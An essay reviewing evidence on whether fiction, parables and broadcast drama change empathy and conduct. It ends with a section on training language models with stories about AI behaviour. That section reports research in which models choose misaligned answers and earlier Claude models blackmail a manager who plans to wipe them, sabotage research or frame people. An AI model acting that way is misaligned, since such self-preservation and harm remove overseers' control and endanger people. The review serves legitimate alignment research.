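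*A point to reading*, Science in the Classroom's annotated reprint of the paper, describes its five experiments. In the first, researchers randomly assigned 86 adults to read one short text each. The text was either literary fiction by Anton Chekhov, Don DeLillo or Lydia Davis, or nonfiction about potatoes, bamboo or a common bird. Everyone then took the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, in which people look at 36 photographs of the area around a person's eyes and choose which of four words, such as "irritated" or "playful", best describes each person's state of mind. Those who had read literary fiction scored higher (p = 0.01).

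This comparison can't show that fiction was responsible, because reading about potatoes doesn't involve thinking about people, as reading Chekhov does. A good biography might have had the same effect.

The other four experiments, with 114, 69, 72 and 356 people, avoided this problem by comparing literary with popular fiction. Readers of literary fiction were better at recognising emotions each time, from whole faces in one experiment and from eyes in the other three. In the largest experiment, they scored 1.25 points higher out of 36 than readers of popular fiction. They also did better than people who had read nothing. Kidd and Castano described the improvement as temporary.

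In *The Effect of Reading a Short Passage of Literary Fiction on Theory of Mind*, Van Kuijk, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2018) questioned the published statistics for the four comparisons with popular fiction, which correspond to p-values of about 0.06, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01. If an effect is real and the experiments are large enough to detect it, most p-values should be well below 0.05. A cluster around 0.05 is more typical of chance findings, or of researchers choosing, perhaps without noticing, the analysis that gave a significant result. Four p-values are too few to prove either explanation, so the experiments needed repeating with more people.

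### Larger experiments

Panero and colleagues (2016), in *Does reading a single passage of literary fiction really improve theory of mind?*, combined the work of three independent research groups. They randomly assigned 792 people to read literary fiction, popular fiction, nonfiction or nothing. Literary fiction had no significant advantage over any of the alternatives. Samur and colleagues (2017), in *Does a single session of reading literary fiction prime enhanced mentalising performance?*, used the original literary texts and the same test in four more experiments, with 1,006 people in total, and found no effect in any experiment.

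Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated the Chekhov experiment as part of a project to replicate 21 findings published in *Nature* and *Science*. It was one of eight that failed to replicate, according to the Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018). In the first round, with 285 people, those who read literary fiction scored slightly lower than those who read nonfiction. The researchers then increased the sample to 714 people, which gave them a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect half the size of the original, but they still found none.

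Kidd and Castano objected that such replications included people who had not really read the texts. The objection is reasonable, since many participants were working online for a small payment and could click through a story in seconds. But excluding fast readers can bias the comparison. If impatient people give up on a difficult literary story more often than on a thriller, removing them leaves a more patient group in the literary condition, and patient people may also look more carefully at photographs of eyes. Larsen and colleagues' sticker experiment had a similar weakness, because they analysed only the children who could answer questions about the story.

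The data don't settle this disagreement. Van Kuijk and colleagues report that when Kidd and Castano reanalysed Panero's data using their own exclusion criteria, readers of literary fiction scored higher than readers of popular fiction. Panero and colleagues replied, in *No support for the claim that literary fiction uniquely and immediately improves…*, that even this reanalysis did not reproduce the original pattern of results.

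Van Kuijk and colleagues also successfully replicated the largest of the original experiments. Among 393 people, those who had read literary fiction scored 1.46 points higher than those who had read popular fiction (p = 0.001). However, members of the same team had already published an analysis of these data in a Dutch journal, with slightly different exclusions, and found no effect. The main difference was that the Dutch analysis left out anyone who had spent less than 30 seconds on any page, while the later one left out only people who averaged less than 30 seconds a page. If careless readers were hiding a real effect, the stricter rule should have made it clearer, but the effect disappeared when that rule was used.

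In 2019 Kidd and Castano published three preregistered experiments of their own in *Reading literary fiction and theory of mind*. Preregistering means recording the plan in advance so that nobody can pick a convenient analysis afterwards. One experiment replicated the original finding. They classed the other two as "uninformative" failures, meaning that the results were not significant but could not rule out an effect big enough for the original experiment to have detected. If literary fiction had no effect, at least one of three experiments would succeed about 7 times in 100, so this is weak evidence of an effect. The experiments also measured how much weight people gave to intentions when they judged an action. Literary fiction increased that weight in one experiment, reduced it in another and made no significant difference in the third.

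FORRT's *Reading Literary Fiction Improves Theory of Mind*, a page in an online record of replications, lists four failed replications, one mixed result and one success. The list includes the Dutch data twice, once as a failure and once as a success.

Van Kuijk and colleagues pooled six experiments, including their own and some of the originals. Readers of literary fiction scored an average of 0.79 points out of 36 higher than readers of popular fiction, with an interval from −0.06 to 1.66. The evidence does not support the original claim that reading one short text reliably improves scores, but a much smaller effect is still possible.

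Even a small effect on the test is hard to interpret because scores depend heavily on vocabulary. People have to distinguish between words for similar states of mind. Van Kuijk and colleagues suggest that literary fiction may simply make readers pay more attention to word meanings.

### Pooling the experiments

Dodell-Feder and Tamir (2017), in *Fiction reading has a small positive impact on social cognition*, combined 53 results from 14 studies of fiction and social understanding, using both published and unpublished data. On average, people who had read fiction did slightly better than those who had read nonfiction or nothing (g = 0.15, interval 0.02 to 0.29). They describe this result as robust, and its size changed little when they left out one study at a time. But leaving out any one of four studies, including Kidd and Castano's original paper, pushed the p-value just above 0.05, so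 the result was no longer statistically significant.

The later meta-analysis by Wimmer and colleagues is much larger, with 371 results from 70 experiments and about 11,000 people. It covers knowledge, moral thinking and attitudes to other groups as well as social understanding. The average effect was almost the same (g = 0.14), with a narrower interval of 0.06 to 0.21.

The benefit of reading fiction depended on what the comparison group did. It was 0.23 when that group read nothing but only 0.10 when it read nonfiction, so part of the benefit seems to come from reading in general. It was 0.31 when the comparison group watched fiction, which oddly suggests that watching a story is worse for people than doing nothing. That figure comes from only 14 results, and Wimmer and colleagues advise caution.

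Only empathy (0.16) and mentalizing (0.15) showed gains that chance would not easily explain. This does not show that fiction improves only these two outcomes. The estimate for judgements about other groups was almost the same (0.14), although its interval ran from −0.07 to 0.35, and Wimmer and colleagues found no reliable differences between any of the outcomes. They also counted the eyes test, in which people match words to photographs, as a measure of empathy, whereas Dodell-Feder and Tamir counted it as mentalizing. The newer empathy result therefore partly reflects skill at this matching task.

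A bigger concern is that published experiments had an average effect of 0.18, while unpublished ones averaged only 0.04 (interval −0.11 to 0.18). The difference just missed significance (p = 0.051). Other checks gave no sign that researchers had manipulated their analyses to reach significance, but these checks can't rule out that many unsuccessful experiments went unreported. If so, the true average is below 0.14 and could be close to zero.

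### What a g of 0.14 means

Suppose we pick one person at random from the fiction group and one from the control group, and ask how often the fiction reader has the higher score. If scores follow a bell curve in both groups, the answer is

P = Φ(g / √2),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. With g = 0.14, this gives Φ(0.099), or about 54 per cent. If fiction did nothing, it would be 50 per cent. In 100 such pairs, then, the fiction reader would come out ahead about 54 times instead of 50. At the ends of the confidence interval, the figure would be 52 or 56.

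In van Kuijk and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation on the eyes test was a little over four points. An effect of 0.14 would therefore be about 0.6 of a point on a test with 36 photographs, too little to notice in a friend who had just read a short story. Dodell-Feder and Tamir argue that even a small benefit could matter, because reading is cheap and pleasant and many people could do it. That would be a good argument if the benefit lasted and carried over to daily life, but the experiments provide little evidence about either.

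To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, each of two equal groups needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / g² = 15.68 / 0.0196 = 800

people. Detecting the smaller advantage over nonfiction (0.10) would take nearly 1,600 in each group. Dodell-Feder and Tamir give a lower figure, 551 per group for an effect of 0.15, but they assume a test that looks only for improvement. Since fiction might also do harm, a test that can detect a change in either direction is more suitable.

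The typical experiment in Wimmer and colleagues' collection had about 50 people in each group, which gave it an 11 per cent chance of detecting the average effect of 0.14. With groups of that size, a difference is significant only if it reaches about 0.4, almost three times the average. If the average is right, any experiment of that size that found a significant effect must have greatly overestimated it. This would explain much of the dispute over literary fiction without anyone having been dishonest.

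### Warming up or getting better

Even if the average is accurate, readers may not have learned anything. Adults have had decades of practice at understanding people, and a few more pages are unlikely to add much. A more plausible explanation is priming, in which using a mental process makes it easier to use again soon afterwards. A reader who has spent twenty minutes wondering why a character is lying to her sister is already thinking about other minds when the photographs appear, and may do slightly better as a result.

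If fiction improves readers' empathy through practice, longer texts should help more and the benefit should last. If it only primes them, a short text could help as much as a long one, and the benefit should fade once they turn to something else. Wimmer and colleagues found that longer reading assignments did not produce larger effects, which fits priming better. But this was a weak test because most of the texts had between 1,500 and 6,000 words. A person can read 6,000 words in under half an hour, while a long novel takes many hours.

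There is some evidence for a longer-lasting effect. Dodell-Feder and Tamir cite Bal and Veltkamp (2013), who found that empathy had increased a week after reading. They also note that the only study they included that assigned a whole book had some of the largest effects. These are good reasons to run longer experiments, but not to assume they would find an effect. Bal and Veltkamp's paper also contributed the most negative of the 53 results (g = −0.55).

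### A lifetime of reading

Researchers can't randomly assign people to read or avoid novels for decades, so they measure how much fiction people have read and check whether those who have read more do better on tests of empathy. One common measure is the Author Recognition Test, in which people tick the names of real authors on a list that also contains invented names. This avoids relying on people's own estimates of how much they read.

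Wimmer and colleagues pooled 559 such correlations from 114 studies, with about 30,500 people. The average correlation was 0.16 (interval 0.13 to 0.19). A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and squaring it gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, here less than 3 per cent. The correlation for nonfiction was smaller, at 0.09. The table compares the experiments with the studies of lifetime reading, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

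| Outcome | Experiments (g) | Lifetime fiction reading (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.16 (0.07 to 0.24) | 0.11 (0.08 to 0.15) |
| Mentalizing | 0.15 (0.03 to 0.27) | 0.09 (0.04 to 0.13) |
| Judgements about other groups | 0.14 (−0.07 to 0.35) | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.15) |
| Moral thinking | 0.08 (−0.03 to 0.18) | 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.17) |
| Verbal ability | not included | 0.43 (0.35 to 0.50) |
| General cognitive ability | not included | 0.26 (0.22 to 0.32) |

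The two columns use different units, so 0.16 in one is not the same size as 0.16 in the other.

Something other than years of practice could explain the results in the right-hand column. People who are already curious about others may choose to read more novels. A third factor, such as education, could also lead people both to read more and to score higher. Wimmer and colleagues used raw correlations, without adjusting for such differences.

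Verbal ability could explain the link between reading fiction and empathy. It has by far the strongest correlation with reading fiction, at 0.43, and a large vocabulary helps on the eyes test. If verbal ability had a correlation of 0.25 with scores on an empathy test (an invented figure), it alone would produce a correlation between reading and empathy of about 0.43 × 0.25, or 0.11, even if the two had no direct connection. Wimmer and colleagues found the same correlation for empathy.

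This calculation doesn't rule out an effect of novels. Reading probably increases vocabulary, which might in turn improve scores. Dodell-Feder and Tamir think people with good social skills are probably drawn to fiction, which then improves their skills further. The correlations fit this account, but they would look much the same if fiction didn't make anyone more empathic.

Moral thinking is the only outcome in the right-hand column whose interval includes zero. If stories gradually improved people's values, a lifetime of reading should improve this outcome.

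### What else readers might learn

A story that can make its readers more understanding can presumably also mislead them. Gregory Currie and Stacie Friend, philosophers who worked on the larger meta-analysis, have written about this possibility. Goffin and Friend (2022) accept that some experiments show fiction reducing prejudice, including against Arab Muslims. Wimmer and colleagues summarise them as arguing that these experiments don't rule out that fiction sometimes increases prejudice, and that harmful effects are more likely than good ones.

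Researchers who want to show that fiction can reduce prejudice tend to pick a story with a sympathetic character from an unpopular group. This is a sensible way to find out what fiction can do, but it reveals little about what people absorb from the books they choose for themselves. A thriller whose villains all come from one country could just as well increase prejudice against people from that country. In two of their 2019 experiments, Kidd and Castano found that readers saw the characters in popular fiction as more predictable and stereotyped than those in literary fiction.

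Fiction can also spread factual errors. Wimmer and colleagues cite several experiments in which readers picked up false information from stories, although they knew that novelists don't always stick to the facts. One explanation, from Best (2020), is that readers remember a claim but forget its source. For example, a reader might remember that a certain poison has no taste but forget that she learned it from a detective novel. Appel and Richter (2007) reported that the persuasive effects of fiction grew over time. If that is right, and the gain in empathy is only temporary, the false beliefs could outlast it.

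We can learn very little about these risks from the average of 0.14, because only about a fifth of the results behind it concerned anything undesirable, such as prejudice. Wimmer and colleagues also had to leave out many of the experiments on false information, because everyone in them had read fiction and so there was no comparison group.

Currie (2020) raises a different worry, that feeling for fictional characters might sometimes reduce empathy for real people. He draws on research into moral self-licensing, in which people who feel they have already been good allow themselves to be less good afterwards. A reader who has cried over a fictional orphan may feel that she has cared enough for one day. She might still do very well on the eyes test, so checking whether Currie is right would require observing how she treats someone who needs her help.

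## Parables, moral reminders and broadcast drama: what adults do

Some researchers have recorded what adults do after a story or a moral reminder, such as whether they stop for a stranger, cheat for money or offer part of their pay to charity. Others have tested radio, television and film dramas on whole communities in Africa, though some of their evidence about behaviour is self-reported.

### The man in the doorway

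In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) tested whether a famous story about helping makes people more likely to help. In December 1970, students at Princeton Theological Seminary walked one at a time through an alley where a man sat slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed. He coughed twice and groaned as each student passed.

A few minutes earlier, each student had read a passage and agreed to record a short talk about it in the building next door. Some read the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which robbers leave a man half dead by the road. A priest and a Levite, who helped at the temple, pass by on the other side, but a Samaritan, a religious outcast, stops and looks after him. The other students read about careers for seminary graduates. An assistant then told some students they were late, told others to go straight over, and told the rest they had a few minutes to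 spare. The researchers randomly assigned both the passage and the level of hurry.

Sixteen of the 40 students in the analysis helped, either by stopping or by telling someone about the man. Sixty-three per cent of those with time to spare helped, compared with 45 per cent of those told to go straight over and 10 per cent of those who were late. Fifty-three per cent of students about to speak on the parable helped, compared with 29 per cent of those about to speak on careers. This difference was not statistically significant. Darley and Batson acknowledged that it favoured the parable group, but concluded that thinking about the Good Samaritan "did not increase helping behavior".

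*Does the Good Samaritan Parable Increase Helping?* (Greenwald, 1975) reanalysed the data and argued that they do not support a conclusion of no effect. The percentages correspond to 10 of 19 students and 6 of 21, a gap of 24 percentage points with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −6 to 54. The parable could therefore have had no effect or made students far more likely to help. With groups this small, the experiment had only about a one in three chance of detecting a true 24-point effect. It would have needed about 65 students in each group to have the usual 80 per cent chance.

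Darley and Batson's results are weak evidence that the parable worked. If the parable raised the share of people who helped from 30 to 50 per cent, these exact results would be about three times as likely as if 40 per cent of people helped regardless of which passage they had read. A reader who already thought the parable probably helps a little should be slightly more confident after seeing the results.

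Darley and Batson predicted from the parable itself that religious thoughts would not make people more helpful, since the priest and the Levite presumably had plenty of them and didn't stop to help. They treated the lack of a significant difference as confirming this prediction. But the experiment was so small that almost any modest benefit would also have produced a non-significant result.

The effect of being in a hurry has better support, but only ten students were late, and one of them helped. If a second had helped, a simple comparison with the other 30 students would not have been significant. Darley and Batson also rated each student's help from 0 (did not notice that the man might need help) to 5 (refused to leave him, or insisted on taking him somewhere else), and hurry predicted these ratings more clearly. The table shows the average ratings and the group sizes inferred from them.

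| Time pressure | Talk on the parable | Talk on careers |
|---|---|---|
| A few minutes to spare | 3.8 (5 students) | 1.7 (3 students) |
| Told to go straight over | 2.0 (10 students) | 1.7 (12 students) |
| Late | 1.0 (4 students) | 0.5 (6 students) |

Only four students in the analysis of this experiment were both late and due to speak on the Good Samaritan. That is little evidence for the popular retelling, in which seminarians rush past a sick man on their way to preach about the parable. Darley and Batson do report that some students on their way to give that talk stepped over him. The evidence that the parable helped is just as weak, since most of its apparent benefit comes from comparing one group of five unhurried students with another of three.

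The top score, 5, is also an odd measure of kindness. The man told anyone who stopped that he had taken his medicine and only needed to rest. A student who asked if he was all right and believed his answer scored 3. Some students scored 5 because they would not leave until he had asked them several times, while he grew increasingly panicky that the next student would arrive.

In later interviews, nearly all the hurried students agreed that the man might have needed help, but many had not realised this as they passed him. Others had noticed, and arrived looking anxious. Darley and Batson point out that these students had a reason to keep going, because somebody was waiting for them. A moral story can't easily help with either problem. The students knew the parable's lesson and met a situation very close to it, but they still had to recognise that the lesson applied and decide that helping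 the man mattered more than being on time.

### Recalling the Ten Commandments

The seminary students surely knew the Good Samaritan already, so reading the parable was closer to a reminder than a lesson. In *The Dishonesty of Honest People*, Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008) tested a reminder without a story by asking people to recall the Ten Commandments. The experiment can't show whether stories change behaviour, but it does test whether they could do so by bringing a familiar norm to mind.

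Mazar and colleagues think that most people want to profit from cheating but also want to see themselves as honest. People can do both by cheating a little and not thinking about it much. A reminder of moral standards should make this harder. They expected a reminder of the Ten Commandments to work even for people who did not believe in God or could not remember any of the commandments, as long as they knew the commandments were moral rules.

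In one experiment, 229 students had two minutes to write down either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read in high school. They then had four minutes to work on 20 grids of numbers, finding two numbers in each grid that added up to exactly 10. Two students chosen at random would receive $10 for every grid they had solved. Some students handed in their working. The others tore out the page of grids, kept it and reported only a score, so they could cheat without anyone finding out.

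Students who handed in their working solved an average of 3.1 grids whichever list they had written. Among those who could cheat, the average was 4.2 after recalling books and 2.8 after recalling the commandments. Mazar and colleagues concluded that the reminder had eliminated cheating. The difference of about 1.4 grids is a fairly large effect, but it came from groups of only 50 and 56 students.

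Ten years later, Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, repeated the experiment in laboratories across Europe, North America, Israel and Turkey. The original researchers supplied their materials and approved the plan, which all the laboratories followed. The main analysis covered 19 laboratories and 4,674 students, about 2,300 of whom had the chance to cheat.

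Students who could cheat reported 0.11 *more* grids after recalling the commandments than after recalling books, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.31, so the reminder reduced the average score by at most about a tenth of a grid. The original study's interval, a reduction of 0.29 to 2.61 grids, does not overlap with this one. Results varied between laboratories no more than expected by chance, and the reminder did not work reliably better where students were more religious. FORRT's page on *The Dishonesty of Honest People* lists no other attempt to replicate the experiment.

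The students hardly seem to have cheated at all, which would leave little for a reminder to reduce. After recalling books, those who could cheat reported only 0.15 more grids than those who couldn't, with an interval that included zero. The difference in the original experiment was 1.16. The temptation was also weak. In the original experiment, only two of the 229 students won, so claiming an extra grid was worth about nine cents on average.

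The original comparison may also have exaggerated how much people cheat. Mazar and colleagues used students' own reports when they could cheat, but counted correctly circled answers when they could not. If students who could not cheat solved a grid but forgot to circle the numbers, the other group would have looked dishonest by comparison. When Verschuere and colleagues made the same comparison, the gap was 0.56 grids after the books and 0.83 after the commandments. Whichever measure they used, they found no sign that the reminder made anyone more honest.

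The replication is strong evidence against one reminder on one task, and weaker evidence against reminders in general. Someone recalling the Ten Commandments may not connect them with a number puzzle. Cialdini and colleagues' handbill on a clean floor was a much more direct reminder, because it drew attention to littering where people could litter. The parable of the Good Samaritan was also about the situation the seminary students then faced. But the replication makes it harder to believe that "Pinocchio" or "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" could improve behaviour much just by bringing morality to mind.

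### A pound for the animals

Stories can also tell people about suffering they have never thought much about. Anna Sewell's novel *Black Beauty*, narrated by a working horse, is a famous example. Petterson, Currie and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of narratives on attitudes toward animal welfare and pro-social behaviour*, credit it with prompting bans on many common forms of cruelty. The case is impressive, but we can't test whether the bans would have happened without the book.

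Małecki and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of an extract from a Polish novel about a monkey whom people abuse and exploit. According to Petterson and colleagues, 62 Polish readers were assigned either this extract or a text about the discovery of the Higgs boson, and those who read about the monkey expressed more concern for animals a week later. A different group of 410 people showed no such effect after two months. Readers were also no more willing to give to an animal charity straight after reading.

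Petterson and colleagues tested an English translation in three preregistered experiments with British adults. After reading, people said whether they would donate £1 of their pay to an animal charity. The first experiment took about 12 minutes at £7.52 an hour, so £1 was roughly two-thirds of their pay. This is a better measure than asking people how much they care, but it is still a stated decision, which Petterson and colleagues call willingness to donate.

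The published results give average ranks instead of percentages. For a yes-or-no answer, we can recover the difference between two groups in the share willing to donate, *p*₁ − *p*₂, from their average ranks *R*₁ and *R*₂ and the total number of people ranked, *N*:

*p*₁ − *p*₂ = 2(*R*₁ − *R*₂) / *N*.

In the first comparison below, for example, the average ranks among 240 people were 128.63 and 112.24, which gives a difference of about 14 percentage points.

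| What people read | Compared with | Difference in share willing to donate |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction about the monkey, with milder abuse | Article on dark matter | +14 points |
| True story about a monkey | Article on dark matter | +15 points |
| Factual description of a monkey | Article on dark matter | +6 points (not significant) |
| Fiction about the monkey, with the original violence | Unrelated text | −15 points |
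| Fiction about a monkey or a lizard | True story about the same kind of animal | +3 points (not significant) |

The first two results are encouraging, but they come from a comparison without proper random assignment. Petterson and colleagues first compared the three monkey texts and found no reliable differences in willingness to donate. They then recruited a separate group to read about dark matter, and the people in that group may already have differed from the earlier participants. The true story also did as well as the novel, so fiction had no special advantage.

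The second experiment did assign people at random to the monkey story or an unrelated text. This time the story made people less willing to donate, by about as much as it had seemed to help before. Nobody predicted this. It fits the worry of Currie, one of the paper's authors, that feeling for a fictional character can leave people thinking they have done their share. The more violent version of the story might also have put readers off. But with opposite results from two fairly small comparisons, the simplest explanation is that the story makes little difference to giving and that the differences arose by chance. The analysis also left out nearly a third of the people recruited, which could have made the two groups less alike.

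In the third experiment, people who read fiction expressed more concern for animals than those who read a true story, by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale (a g of about 0.4). They also expressed more concern for nature in general, and it made no difference whether they had read about a monkey or a lizard. But they were not reliably more willing to give up a pound. The interval for that difference runs from about −6 to 13 percentage points, so a modest benefit remains possible.

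### Drama for a whole village

All these adults read or wrote something once, for a few minutes, and then acted alone. A broadcast drama can run for months, and its listeners know that their neighbours are following it too.

Paluck (2009), in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, tested a radio soap opera in Rwanda, where radio had helped to incite the genocide of 1994. *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn") is about two communities in conflict, and some of its characters resist leaders who encourage violence. Paluck matched a dozen or so communities in pairs, then randomly assigned one community in each pair to hear the soap opera and the other to hear a soap opera about health. Groups of neighbours in every community met regularly for a year to listen to recordings, so both conditions provided the same company and entertainment.

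The programme did little to change listeners' personal beliefs about prejudice and violence, but it changed their views of what people around them do or ought to do, on matters such as intermarriage, trust and speaking up when they disagree. It also changed their behaviour. At the end of the year, the research team gave each group a stereo and a set of tapes to share, and recorded how its members decided who would look after these. Groups that had followed the health drama tended to accept the first suggestion, which was to hand everything to a local leader. Groups that had followed *Musekeweya* argued more, and more often proposed managing the stereo together.

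The measure is clever because nobody thought of the stereo as a test. But each community made only one decision, so the comparison has about as many observations as there were communities. Listeners also discussed the programme with each other, and those conversations may have mattered as much as the plot.

Two later trials were much larger. In *The Entertaining Way to Behavioral Change* (2019), Banerjee, La Ferrara and Orozco-Olvera showed young people in Nigerian cities either *MTV Shuga*, a television drama about relationships and HIV, or a series with no educational aim. In *Countering Violence Against Women by Encouraging Disclosure* (2020), Donald Green, Wilke and Cooper showed short films alongside feature films in Ugandan villages. In some villages, chosen at random, the short films were meant to discourage violence against women and encourage people to report it.

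| Trial | What chance assigned | Exposure | Beliefs and norms | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | A dozen or so communities | A year of radio episodes | Little change in personal beliefs; perceived norms changed | More open disagreement and shared decisions (observed) |
| Nigeria | About 80 screening centres, with some 5,000 viewers | Eight television episodes | Better knowledge and attitudes about HIV | Twice as likely to get an HIV test; fewer sexually transmitted infections among women |
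| Uganda | 112 villages | A few short films | No change in attitudes condoning violence | More willing to report violence; fewer women had experienced it (both self-reported) |

The infection results from Nigeria are especially valuable because they come from medical tests, which viewers could not change to please the researchers. The evidence from Uganda depends on what people told interviewers months later. Seeing a film that condemns violence might change how a woman describes her own marriage, although a film that encourages women to speak up would be more likely to increase reports of violence than to reduce them.

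### What the neighbours think

A drama could change people's conduct without changing their beliefs about right and wrong, by changing how they expect others to react. Suppose a woman in a Ugandan village hears the man next door beating his wife. She may already think this is wrong but keep quiet because she expects everyone to call her a gossip. A film in which a neighbour speaks up and other people support her gives the woman a reason to expect support too. If she watched it with half the village, she also knows that the others saw it. She can then report the man, even though her view of violence hasn't changed.

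This would explain why perceived norms and behaviour changed in Rwanda while personal beliefs mostly did not. It could also explain why reading a story about a monkey had so little effect, since someone reading alone at a computer learns nothing about what her neighbours would think of her.

Arias (2019), in *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?*, studied the effects of a radio programme about violence against women in Mexico. People became more likely to reject such violence when their community heard the programme publicly, but attitudes did not change among those who heard it privately. Public listeners also became more pessimistic about whether violence would decline. These results come from survey answers, so they do not show whether people's conduct changed.

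The Nigerian trial doesn't fit this explanation well. Banerjee and colleagues varied both the messages viewers received about other people's views and whom they watched with, but neither made a reliable difference. The drama worked better for viewers who said they were more involved in the story, as Green and Brock's theory of transportation predicts. Perhaps norms matter less for an HIV test, which a person can take without the neighbours knowing, than for public acts such as arguing with a leader or reporting a violent husband. This is a guess, because the trials also differed in country, subject and length.

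Getting an audience to talk can also do harm. In *Is It Better Not to Talk?*, Paluck (2010) compared regions of the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo where a radio soap opera promoting tolerance aired alone with regions where a talk show encouraging discussion followed it. Listeners who also heard the talk show discussed the issues more, but became less tolerant, thought more about their grievances, and were less willing to help members of groups they disliked.

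## Training language models on stories about well-behaved AI

Researchers wanted to teach machines values through stories well before chatbots became popular. In *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, Riedl and Harrison (2016) argued that programmers can't list every harmful thing a machine might do, so the machine has to learn values. They hypothesised that a machine that understood stories could learn the values a culture takes for granted. From stories about collecting medicine, for example, it could learn that people usually queue and pay, even though few programmers would think to write a rule against stealing the medicine.

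Their system, Quixote, relied on an earlier program that collected story plots from people online and worked out the usual order of events. Quixote converted this order into rewards. According to Georgia Tech's announcement, an agent learning by trial and error received larger rewards for acting like a story's protagonist than for acting randomly or like its villain.

*Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, including Riedl and Harrison, 2019) used the children's comic strip *Goofus & Gallant*, about one badly behaved boy and one well-behaved one. It trained programs to classify situations from the strip as acceptable or not, then tested them on two unrelated tasks with little or no extra training.

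These systems used stories as a standard for judging actions. A language model learns from stories more directly, by predicting their words, and it sees an enormous number of them in pretraining, before anyone tries to teach it values.

### Learning to play the villain

Pretraining data also includes a lot of writing about AI, from films about murderous computers to research papers on how a model might deceive its makers. A model that learns to predict this text also learns how AI characters tend to behave, and when later told it is an AI assistant, it may act as such a character would. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, a term Alex Turner used in a 2025 essay, where misalignment means behaving in ways the developers consider wrong. If this hypothesis is right, fiction about hostile machines makes real ones behave worse, and stories about decent machines should improve their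 behaviour.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training several models that differed mainly in the texts about AI in their training data. Each model had 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, which is small by current standards, and trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model's data contained the usual amount of writing about AI. The researchers removed nearly all such writing from another model's data. Two more models had the usual data plus a small share, about 1 per cent, of machine-written texts in which an AI faces a serious temptation. In one model's texts the AI resisted, and in the other's it gave in.

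The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The table gives each model's misalignment rate, the percentage of cases in which it chose the misaligned answer. The last column gives the rate on the first set of questions after all four models had the same further training on conversations.

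| Texts about AI in the training data | Questions the added texts covered | Held-out questions | Covered questions, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual amount | 45 | 40 | 35 |
| Nearly all removed | 31 | 22 | 31 |
| Usual amount plus well-behaved AI | 9 | 6 | 13 |
| Usual amount plus badly behaved AI | 51 | 40 | 27 |

The fall from 45 to 9 per cent is large, but the researchers had generated the added texts to match those questions, with about 2,800 texts about good behaviour for each one. The held-out questions are a better test of transfer because they came from a textbook and had no matching texts. On these, the rate fell by a similar amount, from 40 to 6 per cent. But they had the same format and dealt with the risks that AI safety researchers usually discuss, so this is still fairly near transfer. In the LessWrong discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, one reader guessed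 that much of the effect came from the similarity between the questions and the texts.

Texts about badly behaved AI had much less effect, and none on the held-out questions. A model choosing at random would score 50 per cent, so scores of 45 and 51 are weak evidence of either model's preference. The model trained on the usual data had the strongest tendency to favour one answer position. The researchers asked every question with the answers in both orders, so this tendency pulled its score towards 50. Some of the improvement to 9 per cent may therefore come from telling the answers apart more reliably.

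Texts about bad behaviour had a much larger effect when models saw them only in a short stage at the very end of pretraining. They raised the rate to 74 per cent, while texts about good behaviour added at the same stage cut it to 1 per cent. These results support the hypothesis better than the widely quoted rise to 51 per cent.

The advantage of the good examples shrank after the further training but did not disappear. When the researchers also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rate was 9 per cent with the good examples and 34 per cent without them. The model that had seen bad examples throughout pretraining now did better than the one with the usual data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But when the bad examples came only at the end, the model was still worse, at 46 per cent.

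The experiment also provides weaker evidence about stories than its subject suggests. Science fiction passages were only one type of text used, along with research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters and film plot summaries, and mixes made up entirely of long stories did much worse. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, and they tested small models on choices between two written options, not on actions. The added texts barely changed the models' scores on broad personality traits such as agreeableness, so they seem to have taught the models how an AI should act in one kind of crisis rather than given them a kinder character.

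### Twelve thousand stories about a level-headed AI

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), who work mainly at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used tests in which a model has to act. In one test, a model handling a company's email learns that a manager called Kyle is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. The model can threaten to expose him. In other tests, it can sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. The people and companies are invented, but the model has to decide what to do without being given two options to choose from.

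Earlier Claude models sometimes chose blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues think the main reason was that Anthropic had taught the models to behave well mostly in ordinary chat, so in unfamiliar situations they fell back on what they had learned about AI characters in pretraining. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

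The researchers therefore tried to change those expectations with fiction. They gave a model Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave and why, and had it write stories about a superintelligent AI that lives up to it. They trained a model on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on ordinary conversations, and trained a comparison model on the conversations alone. The model trained on stories misbehaved significantly less in the tests, although the researchers hadn't asked for stories about blackmail or anything else in the tests. The effect therefore transferred further from the training material than in the experiment by Tice and colleagues.

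For a larger experiment, Kutasov and colleagues generated about 12,000 stories, averaging just under 2,000 words. These emphasised what the researchers call good "mental health". The AI character sets boundaries, deals with self-criticism or stays calm in a difficult conversation, and the narrator describes its thoughts and feelings. Many were simply about awkward conversations with users. The researchers added the stories to documents about the constitution, such as imitation blog posts and podcast transcripts. Compared with training on the documents alone, training on the mixture reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour by a factor of between 1.3 and 3, so a model that misbehaved in 30 per cent of cases would instead do so in between 10 and 23 per cent.

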